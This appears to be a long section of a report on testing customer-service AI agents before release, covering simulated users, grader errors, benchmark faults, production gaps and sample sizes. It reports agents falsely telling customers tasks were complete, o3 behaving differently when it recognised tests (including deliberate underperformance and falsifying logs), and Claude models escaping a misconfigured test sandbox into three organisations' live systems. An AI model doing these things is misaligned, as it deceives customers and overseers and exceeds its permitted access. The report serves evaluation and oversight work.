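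Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested the ranking produced by a common release gate, in which a simulated customer talks to each agent and a language model scores the transcripts. Across 25 agents, this ranking correlated at 0.94 with a ranking by task success, and at 0.93 when another company's model played the customer. However, the agents ranged from weak to strong, and the gate was much less reliable for close comparisons, where it would matter most. When two agents' success rates were within ten points of each other, the gate ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% for pairs that were further apart. Task success was also measured with simulated customers, so the study shows that the ranking holds when the simulator changes but doesn't test whether it holds with real people.

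Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones on an online service where people ask agents to build apps, documents and designs. They ranked nine agents by how real users had reacted in about 1,000 sessions per agent, then ranked them again with each of six simulators. The simulator that ranked the agents best, which used the method from *SimulatorArena*, put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real users did. The simulator with the best combined score for realism and ranking got 26 pairs right, and guessing would get about 18. A simulator can miss a real difference between agents, as it did in one example where the user asked for a logo and a banner. One agent produced the image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

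Getting 30 of 36 pairs right is useful for narrowing a field of candidates, but it is weak support for releasing a new version because it scored two points higher. The tasks were also not customer service tasks.

An experiment could settle the question for service agents. It would need perhaps ten agents, including several versions of the same one that score within a few points of each other in simulation. The researchers would publish the simulated ranking first, then randomly assign people to agents on the same tasks and grade every conversation the same way. They would also split the participants in half and check how well one half's ranking predicts the other's, because a simulator shouldn't have to agree with people more than people agree with each other. If simulators ordered the close pairs about as well as the second half of the participants did, the defence would hold for the decisions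 that companies actually make. If they did no better than chance on those pairs, simulated rankings would be useful only for telling strong agents from weak ones.

The obstacle is that a study needs roughly 2,200 human conversations per agent to detect a four-point difference between two agents that succeed about 65% of the time. A tutoring conversation with a person cost $5.33 in *SimulatorArena*. At that rate, the study would cost about $12,000 per agent, or $120,000 for ten, which a large vendor could afford. Companies that already run A/B tests could gather similar evidence for much less. Before each test, they would record which version scored higher in simulation and by how much. After twenty or thirty releases, they would know how often that version also did better with their own customers.

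## Do automated graders and human reviewers catch the failures that matter?

The success rates in these comparisons depend on how accurate the grader is. If a grader passes bad conversations, the agent will look safe no matter how realistic the simulated customers are.

Tests of conversational agents rely on three kinds of check, and each has its own blind spots:

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
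|---|---|---|
| Database check | The records after the conversation | False statements to the customer, skipped confirmations |
| Language model with a rubric | The transcript, sometimes with the tool calls | Wrong records behind a convincing reply |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer reads | Conversations nobody reads, errors that look right |

Suppose the agent tells Mei Davis, the customer in the τ-bench task, that her return is complete when it never called the return tool. A database check will fail the agent, but a language model that reads only the messages will probably pass it. If the agent makes the return but promises the refund a week too early, the database check will pass it, and only a reader who knows the policy will notice the mistake.

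### Failures that look like successes

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how often a failed conversation looks finished in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment with 507 tasks at five fictional organisations, including an online shop, a car insurer and a bank's internal IT desk. As in τ-bench, a simulated user talks to the agent, and the grader compares the final records with the one correct result.

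Across 12 models, 79,853 trials failed. In 80.9% of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records and ended the conversation normally, with a final message and no open question. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no error. The records had a wrong value in 77.6% of the failed trials, an unintended extra change or record in 43.3%, and a missing change or record in 25.4%.

The same models passed 41,827 trials. Even if all of those looked finished, failures made up at least 61% of the trials that looked finished. Some of the 12 models were weak, so the share would be lower for a good model. The signals are also deliberately crude. A language model that compared the tool calls with the company's policy might have caught many of these failures, but the study didn't test that.

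In one failed trial, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for write access. The policy required the agent to handle this as a new access request. Instead, the agent called the tool that grants access, which returned an error because the employee already had read-only access. The agent then told him that he qualified for write access. Only the tool log is certain to show the failed call.

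ThinkingBox can also pass an agent that should fail. In 477 of its tasks, the grader doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that makes the right change but misreports it still passes. The other 30 tasks also grade the final message against a rubric, which may, for example, prohibit disclosing confidential information about a hotel. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the correct final state by breaking mandatory rules.

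*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench conversations with perfect scores and found at least one broken rule in 48 of them (83%). That figure sounds worse than it is because it includes minor violations. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the system's protocol forbids but often doesn't affect the outcome. Skipping the customer's confirmation before a refund is much more serious. A count of broken rules is therefore of little use for a release decision until someone sorts them by how much harm they do.

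### When users and graders disagree

After each τ-bench conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had marked as failures to be successes. They judged 33% of the conversations it had marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes, so they considered at most 67% of these to be full successes, no higher than the share for the marked failures. They also rated the two groups nearly the same for efficiency, smoothness and overall performance.

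The grader may still have been right in some of these cases. Participants could see some of the agent's tool use but not the correct final records, so someone who read that a refund was on its way might not have known that it was going to the wrong card. A participant may also have strayed from the instructions and been happy with a result that didn't match the answer key. The study doesn't separate these causes.

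Users' verdicts are hardest to interpret when the policy requires a refusal. If a customer asks for a ticket change that the fare rules forbid, the agent should refuse, but an agent that breaks the rule will probably get a better rating. The survey sensibly offered a separate answer for tasks that failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained. The grader passed 81% of the conversations in which participants chose that answer. Some of the 33% may be correct refusals of this kind.

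Users are the right people to ask whether they understood the answer and how much effort it took, but they are poor judges of whether the agent should have said yes. The company has to determine that from its own policy and records.

A language model's ratings can't simply replace those of users. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as participants and scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human, on a scale that spans only two points. It also rated the agent's overall performance higher than participants did, by 18% of the scale, but rated task success slightly lower. In Sun and colleagues' study of Amazon's shopping assistant, digital twins agreed with people on objective qualities, such as whether answers were relevant, but gave lower satisfaction ratings. A company therefore can't assume that model graders always inflate scores by a fixed amount that it could subtract.

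### Faults in the tests themselves

A grader may also correctly apply a bad answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for tests of agents and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Two of the criteria are that an agent can succeed at a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that a pass means the agent did succeed. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws on the first criterion and seven on the second.

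In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks ask for something that the agent should refuse, so the correct ending is an unchanged database. An agent that sent only empty replies passed all of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks are of this kind. In a few other tasks, the agent's messages must contain certain text from the database, and an agent that recited the entire database would pass those too.

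On these tasks, a real agent that crashes or gives up gets undeserved credit, because it scores the same as one that explains the fare rules.

Auditors have since found and corrected many other faults. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and retail instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for customers who have several cards on file. Princeton University's leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. In some, the answer key includes cancellations that the policy forbids. The highest score on the full set is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the 26 sound tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, so some of their 70.6% probably reflects bad answer keys rather than lenient users.

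Sierra included corrected tasks in τ³-bench, drawing on an audit by Amazon and on fixes from Anthropic. EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, the documentation for a testing toolkit, lists the total as more than 75 fixes. But even with these corrections, an agent can pass with an empty reply when it should refuse a request, because the database is supposed to stay unchanged. The test also has to check that the agent explained the refusal.

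Bugs in the scoring code can be just as damaging. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine tests of how well models apply written policies. In a set of 96 tax questions, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected a correct answer. Correcting the scorer raised the acceptance rate for each of three models by more than 80 percentage points, with no change to their answers.

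Another scorer was too lenient. The agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether their budget covered it, but the scorer checked only the cost, so replies that were wrong about the budget got full marks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that resets the database to work out the correct answer and doesn't restore the agent's version. Any later check of the database then uses the correct records instead of the agent's, and can pass a task that the agent failed.

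### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

When a language model does the grading, a developer can measure its mistakes on conversations that people have labelled, and then correct for them. Let y again be the share of conversations that the grader flags, TPR its catch rate and FPR its false-flag rate. Luo and Gao's formula, solved for the true share of bad conversations, gives

p = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

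Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for model graders, together with a confidence interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator works only if the grader does better than guessing, so TPR must be larger than FPR.

Suppose a grader catches 70% of bad conversations, wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and flags 1.5% of a new agent's conversations. Then

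p = (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 0.007,

so about 0.7% of the conversations are bad, half the share that the grader flagged. In 10,000 conversations, the rounded numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 51 | 22 | 73 |
| Good | 99 | 9,828 | 9,927 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Two thirds of the flags are false. The grader rarely flags a good conversation, but good conversations outnumber bad ones by more than a hundred to one.

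The result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If that rate were 0.5% rather than 1%, the true share of bad conversations would be 1.4%. If the false-flag rate were 1.5%, false flags alone would account for everything the grader flagged. A developer who tries the grader on 200 good conversations and sees two false flags knows only that the rate is probably between 0.3% and 3.6%. The share of bad conversations could then be between zero and about 1.8%.

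*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. It describes an alternative that takes the share of bad cases people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the grader flags new cases than labelled ones.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, uses the correction for a model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. The paper applies these rates to 65,704 pairs, including a type missing from the labelled set, and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". A company that measures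 its grader on the old agent's conversations and uses it on the new agent's makes the same assumption, but the new agent may fail in ways that the grader doesn't recognise.

People can remove false flags by reading every flagged conversation, which in the example means reading 150 to find about 51 real faults. In Li and colleagues' audit of their simulated users, two language models flagged 6.3% of the simulated users' 19,390 messages as making unsupported or contradictory claims, after debating the cases they disagreed on. Two people then each reviewed 60 of the flagged messages. One confirmed only 32 and the other only 30.

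Both reviewers also read 60 messages that the models had cleared and found nothing wrong with any of them. With a sample this small, the true error rate among cleared messages could still be as high as 6%. Because the models had cleared 93% of all messages, they could have missed more bad messages than they caught. People have to read many conversations that a grader passed to find out what it misses.

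### What manual QA catches and what it misses

Manual QA before a release rarely involves reading enough conversations to find uncommon faults reliably. If a fault affects one conversation in 100, a reviewer who reads 50 has about a 40% chance of seeing it, and may not recognise it.

*SALUS* (2026) examines answer keys rather than conversations. It checked 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. The BIRD team's own manual review and update left 47 of those 68 unchanged. The team may not have examined every task closely, so this is better evidence about the review process than about the reviewers' ability to spot errors. But Meta's reviewers read each conversation and were still often wrong about whether the agent had completed the task.

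The evidence about scripts and reviewers' knowledge of the product is less direct. The medical study comes closest. Its models did far better when they received the whole scenario than when people described it to them. A reviewer who types in every necessary detail from a script tests something closer to the first situation. Similarly, a reviewer who knows the shop allows only one return or exchange per order is unlikely to ask for the exchange after the return has gone through.

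How much reviewers disagree depends a lot on the question. Li and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 95% of 120 messages, but they had written rules, had practised on 40 other messages, and only had to answer yes or no. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a test on data pipelines, measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.85 when reviewers decided whether the agent or the test was at fault, and 0.76 when they chose among 14 types of fault. Staff asked only whether an agent "seems ready" will probably agree less.

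Expert review is most valuable for finding faults that nobody has written a check for. Many of the benchmark faults described above were found because people compared the tasks with the policies and the answer keys. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages. Its reviewers looked for translations that change a task's meaning, such as "gift card" becoming "credit card". Such a translation can be fluent and correctly formatted, yet an agent that follows it will refund the wrong account. Careful readers also dismiss false alarms, as Xiao and Cai did when they dropped a proposed correction after rereading the source document.

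A reviewer who spots a problem also needs the authority to delay the release. OpenAI's testers had misgivings about the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to good metrics and released it. This is a single case, and there seem to be no figures on how often companies overrule their reviewers.

### Evidence that a grader is fit for a release gate

A developer can find a grader's crudest faults in an afternoon by running it on agents whose correct grade is already known. The grader should reject an agent that sends empty replies, one that claims to have issued a refund when it hasn't, and one that makes the right change without asking for confirmation. It should accept an agent that reaches a correct result by an unusual route. Li and colleagues require their grader to reject an agent that does nothing, and Zhu and colleagues recommend building an automatic solver to show that a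 correct solution passes.

The developer also needs error rates measured on conversations with the agent it wants to release. Reviewers should be able to see the records as well as the messages. A good example is *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs labelled for safety, in which two people reviewed each run independently and a third settled disagreements. The sample should include randomly chosen conversations that the grader passed, and enough serious failures to estimate what share the grader catches. If real failures are too rare, the developer has to plant some, although these may be easier to spot. If the grader catches 28 of 30 planted refunds to the wrong card, its true catch rate could still be as low as 79%.

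The grader's false-flag rate has to be low relative to the company's limit on bad conversations. If the company will accept 0.5% bad conversations and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good ones, even a perfect agent would appear to exceed the limit. The company could still use that grader to choose conversations for people to read, but it couldn't base the release decision on the raw flag rate.

A high score for tone also should not offset a refund to the wrong card. *Beyond Task Completion* proposes "integrity gates", which means that a conversation with certain violations fails no matter how well the rest of it went. An agent that issues refunds would need separate checks on the records, on what it told the customer and on whether it asked for confirmation, each with its own measured error rate. It would also need a reviewer who can delay the release for a fault that none of the checks covers.

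## Does an agent behave in production as it did under test?

An agent can pass a test and still do badly with customers, even if the simulated customers lead it into the same mistakes as real ones and the grader is always right. The live system may be slower or messier than the staging copy. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or something may change after the test ends.

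These differences don't always make a test uninformative. Nubank compared offline scores with live results for its baseline card-delivery agent and ten later versions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* reports that versions with fewer offline failures earned higher satisfaction scores. The two best had failure rates 20 to 25 points below the baseline's and satisfaction about 37 points above it, while one version that barely improved offline also barely improved live. This is good evidence that offline tests can detect large improvements, but weaker evidence about small ones, because the baseline could do little more than search help pages and Nubank used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a production problem that hurt every version equally.

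### Missing rules and wrong assumptions

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish two reasons why software can pass its tests and fail in use. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. For example, a company may realise that a person should approve large refunds only after its agent has issued a four-figure one. A model gap is a difference between real conditions and those the test assumed, such as a stand-in for an outside service that accepts unlimited requests when the real service doesn't. ("Model" here means a picture of the surroundings, not a language model.)

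The two gaps need different remedies. Testing on a perfect copy of the payment system won't reveal the missing approval rule, because the large refund will go through and the test will pass. If the rule is written down, testers still won't know what the agent does when the payment system is overloaded. Extra reviewers add little if they all work from the same written policy and staging system.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that either gap is closed while the world keeps changing. They write about software built by AI agents and illustrate the gaps with cases rather than measuring them.

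### Records, services and permissions

Test data is usually tidier than live data. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a test for agents that answer business questions. Its builders had to use open data, which is typically clean, so they added the duplicates and inconsistent formats they had seen in companies' live databases.

Customer histories are also shorter in tests. The τ-bench shop has two orders per customer on average, while a real customer may have dozens, several of them for the same item. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that agents often assume they are starting from an empty or default state, and so buy redundant products. A nearly empty staging database would hide this fault. Because the harness resets the data before each trial, it also doesn't test how an agent with memory uses its notes from earlier conversations.

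The evidence on unreliable tools is mixed. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) reports that realistic complications in the tools lowered agents' performance by 12.0% on average, with irrelevant information causing the most trouble. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), rejecting one tool call in ten at random lowered performance noticeably. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which success fell by up to 50 points when calls to the language model itself failed. Nubank reports a smaller effect in production, where it blames failed model requests for a 1.5-point fall in the share of customers using its product-explanation agent who finished without a human.

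However, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that injecting tool faults with a probability of 20% only slightly reduced the performance of most of the 15 models they tested. Changing the names and formats of data also made little difference. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 general assistant tasks, and they caution that the injected faults are only a subset of those that agents face in practice. The results may differ from other studies partly because retrying does not fix every fault. An agent can recover fairly easily from an error message that disappears on a retry, but *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that some faults persist and others give no signal, such as an out-of-date record that looks valid.

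A timeout can be worse than a plain failure. Suppose the agent asks the payment service to refund Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer, $54.04. The service sends the money, but its confirmation arrives too late, so the agent sees a timeout, tries again and refunds her twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose software that checks whether an action has already happened before repeating it, and gives each request a unique key so that the service can ignore duplicates. They tested it only in a simulated environment. Testers can't find the problem or confirm that the remedy works on a staging system whose payment service always answers at once.

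Permissions can also differ between test and production. If the test account can see every order but the production agent can't, the agent will fail lookups in production that it passed under test. It is more dangerous for a test agent to have access to live systems. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 test runs of Claude models. In three of the runs, models working on security exercises reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and got into the live systems of three organisations. They had been told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A shop should therefore confirm that its staging agent cannot reach the live payment system, rather than rely on telling the agent that the session is a test.

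### Noise, accents and interruptions

Voice agents offer a more direct comparison, because researchers can give the same system the same task with and without noise. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Sierra, tested three voice systems on 278 tasks at a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In the clean condition, the simulated caller had an American accent and a quiet line, and did not interrupt. The realistic condition added other accents, background noise, lost audio, coughs and interruptions. Success rates fell from 31% to 26% for Google's system, from 49% to 35% for OpenAI's and from 51% to 38% for xAI's.

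On the shop tasks, the researchers also added each difficulty separately:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All together | 30% | 45% | 39% |

A company choosing between Google and xAI on clean audio would have slightly preferred xAI, but Google's system did much better with accented callers. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since a success rate near 50% on 114 tasks has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Chance probably explains why xAI's system appeared to improve when callers interrupted it. The drop from clean to realistic audio is better supported, because the researchers ran the shop tasks twice in each condition and the drop was statistically significant for all three systems.

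Live calls could be harder still, because the simulated callers were more patient than real ones and the tools answered instantly. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) notes that tests of how well agents time their tool calls also leave out real delays and failures. On the other hand, the accents were synthetic, and newer systems may cope better than those tested, which date from December 2025 and February 2026.

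Many of the failures began with the identity check. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and could then do nothing else. The usual measure of transcription, the share of words that are wrong, can miss these errors. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless but barely affects this measure. They tested 12 voice systems at ServiceNow and found that accents and noise lowered average scores by up to 0.314 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect varied by system and measure, so a company has to test its own system, preferably with recordings of its own callers.

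### Whether the model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They used a second monitor to find "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work.

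| Conversations | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed from production | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | About 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Replayed conversations look like production because real people wrote the messages. In the other tests, the detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. None of these tests was a customer-service conversation, so the figure of 98.9% or more may not apply to a simulated refund conversation. But simulated customers may be recognizable by other signs, such as writing politely in full sentences.

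The detector shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked. It identified 99.9% of conversations from AIME, a mathematics contest, as tests, but metagaming appeared in 1.5% of them.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3, a model from 2025, sometimes wrote that it was being tested for alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. Awareness doesn't always go with better behaviour, since a model may guess wrongly about what the test rewards. The researchers compared o3 before its safety training with the released version. On a test that tempts a model to answer badly on purpose, metagaming (written reasoning about the test) rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test about falsifying logs,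 metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. OpenAI set aside the tasks where either model mentioned a test, but it could not identify tasks where a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

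For a customer-service agent, the effect is probably small on ordinary requests, because returning the right water bottle is the best action whether or not the customer is real. It could be larger where the agent might take an improper shortcut, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or bending a refund rule for an angry customer. The o3 results come from scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be in a shop.

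A company can run a simple check of whether the agent's model can tell simulated chats from real ones by mixing the two, removing personal details and asking the model to sort them. If the model does no better than guessing, awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain much of any gap between staging and production. If it sorts them well, the company still has to find out whether the agent behaves differently in tests.

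### What changes after the test

Test results can go out of date even if the company keeps the same model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in ChatGPT than it changed from one model to the next, although the change between models was larger for the kinds that varied most.

This could have happened without any change in users' habits, because OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during each deployment. Chance probably contributed too, because a weekly sample may contain very few cases of the behaviours that occur only a few times in 100,000 replies. Even so, a company that measures a failure rate in October can't assume it will hold in December.

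But customers change over time. A shop gets more returns after Christmas, and people who have used an agent for months may write to it differently. Even a change of wording can matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models that handled tool faults well still did worse when the models' instructions were rephrased without changing the meaning.

Switching to a better model can also break a working agent. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new version didn't look up the customer's information before replying unless the prompt explicitly instructed it to. GPT-4.1 had inferred this step from context. After Nubank added one instruction, the GPT-5 version did better with customers and on nearly every offline check, though its answers were longer. Nubank could test before switching, but if a supplier updates a model without changing its name, a company may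 learn of a fault from its customers. The company can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and by rerunning the same tests on a schedule.

### Which changes require retesting

Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping a record that links each claim about a system to its evidence, its assumptions and the conditions that would invalidate it. For a customer-service agent, those conditions might be:

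| Change | What the old evidence no longer supports | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Any claim about how the agent behaves | All tests, with several runs per task, then a small live trial |
| Edited prompt | Possibly any claim, since effects can spread | All regression tests |
| New policy, such as a shorter returns period | Passes on tasks whose right answer has changed | Those tasks with new answer keys, then the regression tests |
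| New tool or wider permissions | Any claim that the agent's worst mistakes are minor | Tests of the new action, then a limited trial of it |
| Changed database or payment service | Results for tasks that use it | Those tasks, with realistic delays and errors |
| New market or mix of requests | The overall success rate | Reweighted scores and new scenarios |
| New grader or simulated user | Comparisons with earlier scores | The old and new agents on the same harness |

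The second row is open to dispute. Nubank reruns every test before it changes models, but it maintains that an edit to one step of the agent's routine doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Dropbox's experience suggests more caution, because changing one word could ruin the accuracy of citations. A test of only the edited step would miss an unexpected side effect elsewhere, and simulated tests are cheap enough that a company saves little by skipping them.

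### How to measure each cause

A company could measure the effect of the environment by running the same agent with the same simulated customers in two versions of staging, one with tidy records and instant services, and the other with an anonymized copy of live records and the delays and errors found in production logs. The company could then add each difficulty separately, as Ray and colleagues did with noise and accents.

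Even a realistic test needs to be checked against what happens in the real world. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matched scenarios in simulated and physical smart homes. Within a single run, the agent's completion status, the system's report and the physical outcome could all differ. They used measured trials to predict where a pass in simulation would be misleading, and their predictions beat a simpler method in all eleven sessions held back for testing. A shop could do something similar on a small scale by having staff buy items, return them through the live agent and check whether the refunds reach their bank accounts.

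A randomised experiment is needed to find out whether evaluation awareness changes the agent's behaviour. The company would give the agent the same tasks with and without signs of a test, such as a customer email address ending in "example.com", and compare how often it skips a confirmation or makes a false claim. The signs must not make the tasks easier or harder. A difference would show that awareness affects how this agent behaves, which can't be established just by detecting awareness.

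To separate changes in the agent from changes in its users, the company can keep the old version running for a small, randomly chosen group of customers. Let S(a, t) be the success rate of version a in month t. Then

S(new, Dec) − S(old, Oct) = [S(new, Dec) − S(old, Dec)] + [S(old, Dec) − S(old, Oct)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new version, and the second is the effect of changes in customers and live systems. Suppose the old version succeeded 80% of the time in October, and in December the old version succeeds 74% of the time and the new one 78%. The new version is four points better than the old one, but its December rate is still two points below the old version's October rate because changes in customers and live systems lowered success by six points.

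Some companies already run such comparisons. Borovkov and colleagues randomly assigned T-Tech's customers to two groups, so both faced the same season and marketing campaigns, and checked that the groups had been alike beforehand. *CARE* (2026) describes running a new customer-service agent alongside the current one and comparing customer satisfaction over the same period. The method works only while the old version stays the same. If the supplier is about to retire the old model, the company should run both versions side by side first.

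## How many test conversations it takes to show that a failure is rare

Even a test that matches production in every respect can be too small to reveal a serious failure that happens once in thousands of conversations. For example, a hypothetical bank plans to release a support agent that can look up accounts, block cards and refund fees, and it expects 100,000 conversations a month. The bank most fears that the agent will give account details to someone who isn't the account holder. This never happened in 500 test conversations.

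### What a clean test rules out

Let p be the true share of conversations in which the agent discloses details to the wrong person. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, the bank would get 500 clean tests less than 1% of the time, so it can more or less rule that rate out. At 0.1%, it would get them 61% of the time, so it can't rule that rate out at all. The usual convention is to draw the line at the rate where a clean result has a 5% chance:

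(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with early trials of medical treatments, gives the exact bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 500 tests, the exact bound is 0.597%, almost the same as the 0.6% from the rule of three.

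| Independent clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Bad conversations a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bank's true rate may be far below 0.6%, or even zero. But an agent that makes several hundred disclosures a month could also pass all 500 tests.

Drug companies have the same problem with side effects that don't appear in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three for these cases, and it also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the bank's 500 tests involved stolen cards, the bound on the failure rate in those conversations is 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the bank's grader caught only 70% of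 disclosures, the bank's overall bound would rise from 0.6% to nearly 0.9%.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 tests with no failures, and it should probably plan for more. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests, so a rule that allows no failures would usually block it. The bank could instead run a longer test that allows one or two failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure in n tests and about 6.3/n after two, so the bank would need roughly 47,000 or 63,000 tests. As with a pilot, it has to fix the number of tests in advance.

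### Why 500 simulated tests may be worth 91

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but the bank's 500 conversations came from 50 scenarios, each run ten times. If the agent has handled one stolen-card scenario correctly nine times, a tenth run adds little evidence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a scenario. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way.

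For m runs of one scenario, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

because each run overlaps with the m − 1 others. The part in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size:

500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 500 / 5.5 ≈ 91.

With a correlation of 0.5, the bank's tests provide as much evidence as about 91 independent tests. With a correlation of 1, they would provide only as much as 50, the number of scenarios.

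A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question in two public tests and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. Those were research and reasoning questions, so a bank should measure the correlation in its own tests. The correlation can be higher when a developer produces many variants of one item. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions give only as much information as about 130 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

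Putting 91 into the rule of three raises the bank's bound from 0.6% to 3.3%, or 3,300 conversations a month. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that this step is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance rather than the chance of a clean run. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate. With the same correlation, that model gives the bank a bound of about 2%. Both bounds are several times higher than the 0.6% the bank would get by treating all 500 tests as independent.

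For a fixed number of runs, more scenarios are better than more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, for a typical mix of easy and hard questions, running 100 questions four times gives a 68% lower standard error than running ten questions 40 times. But the scenarios have to be really different, and changing the customer's name and the amount of the fee doesn't give the bank a new one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined maths questions generated from templates. As the number of templates fell and the number of questions stayed the same, the share of supposed 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 99% to 54%.

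### Succeeding every time

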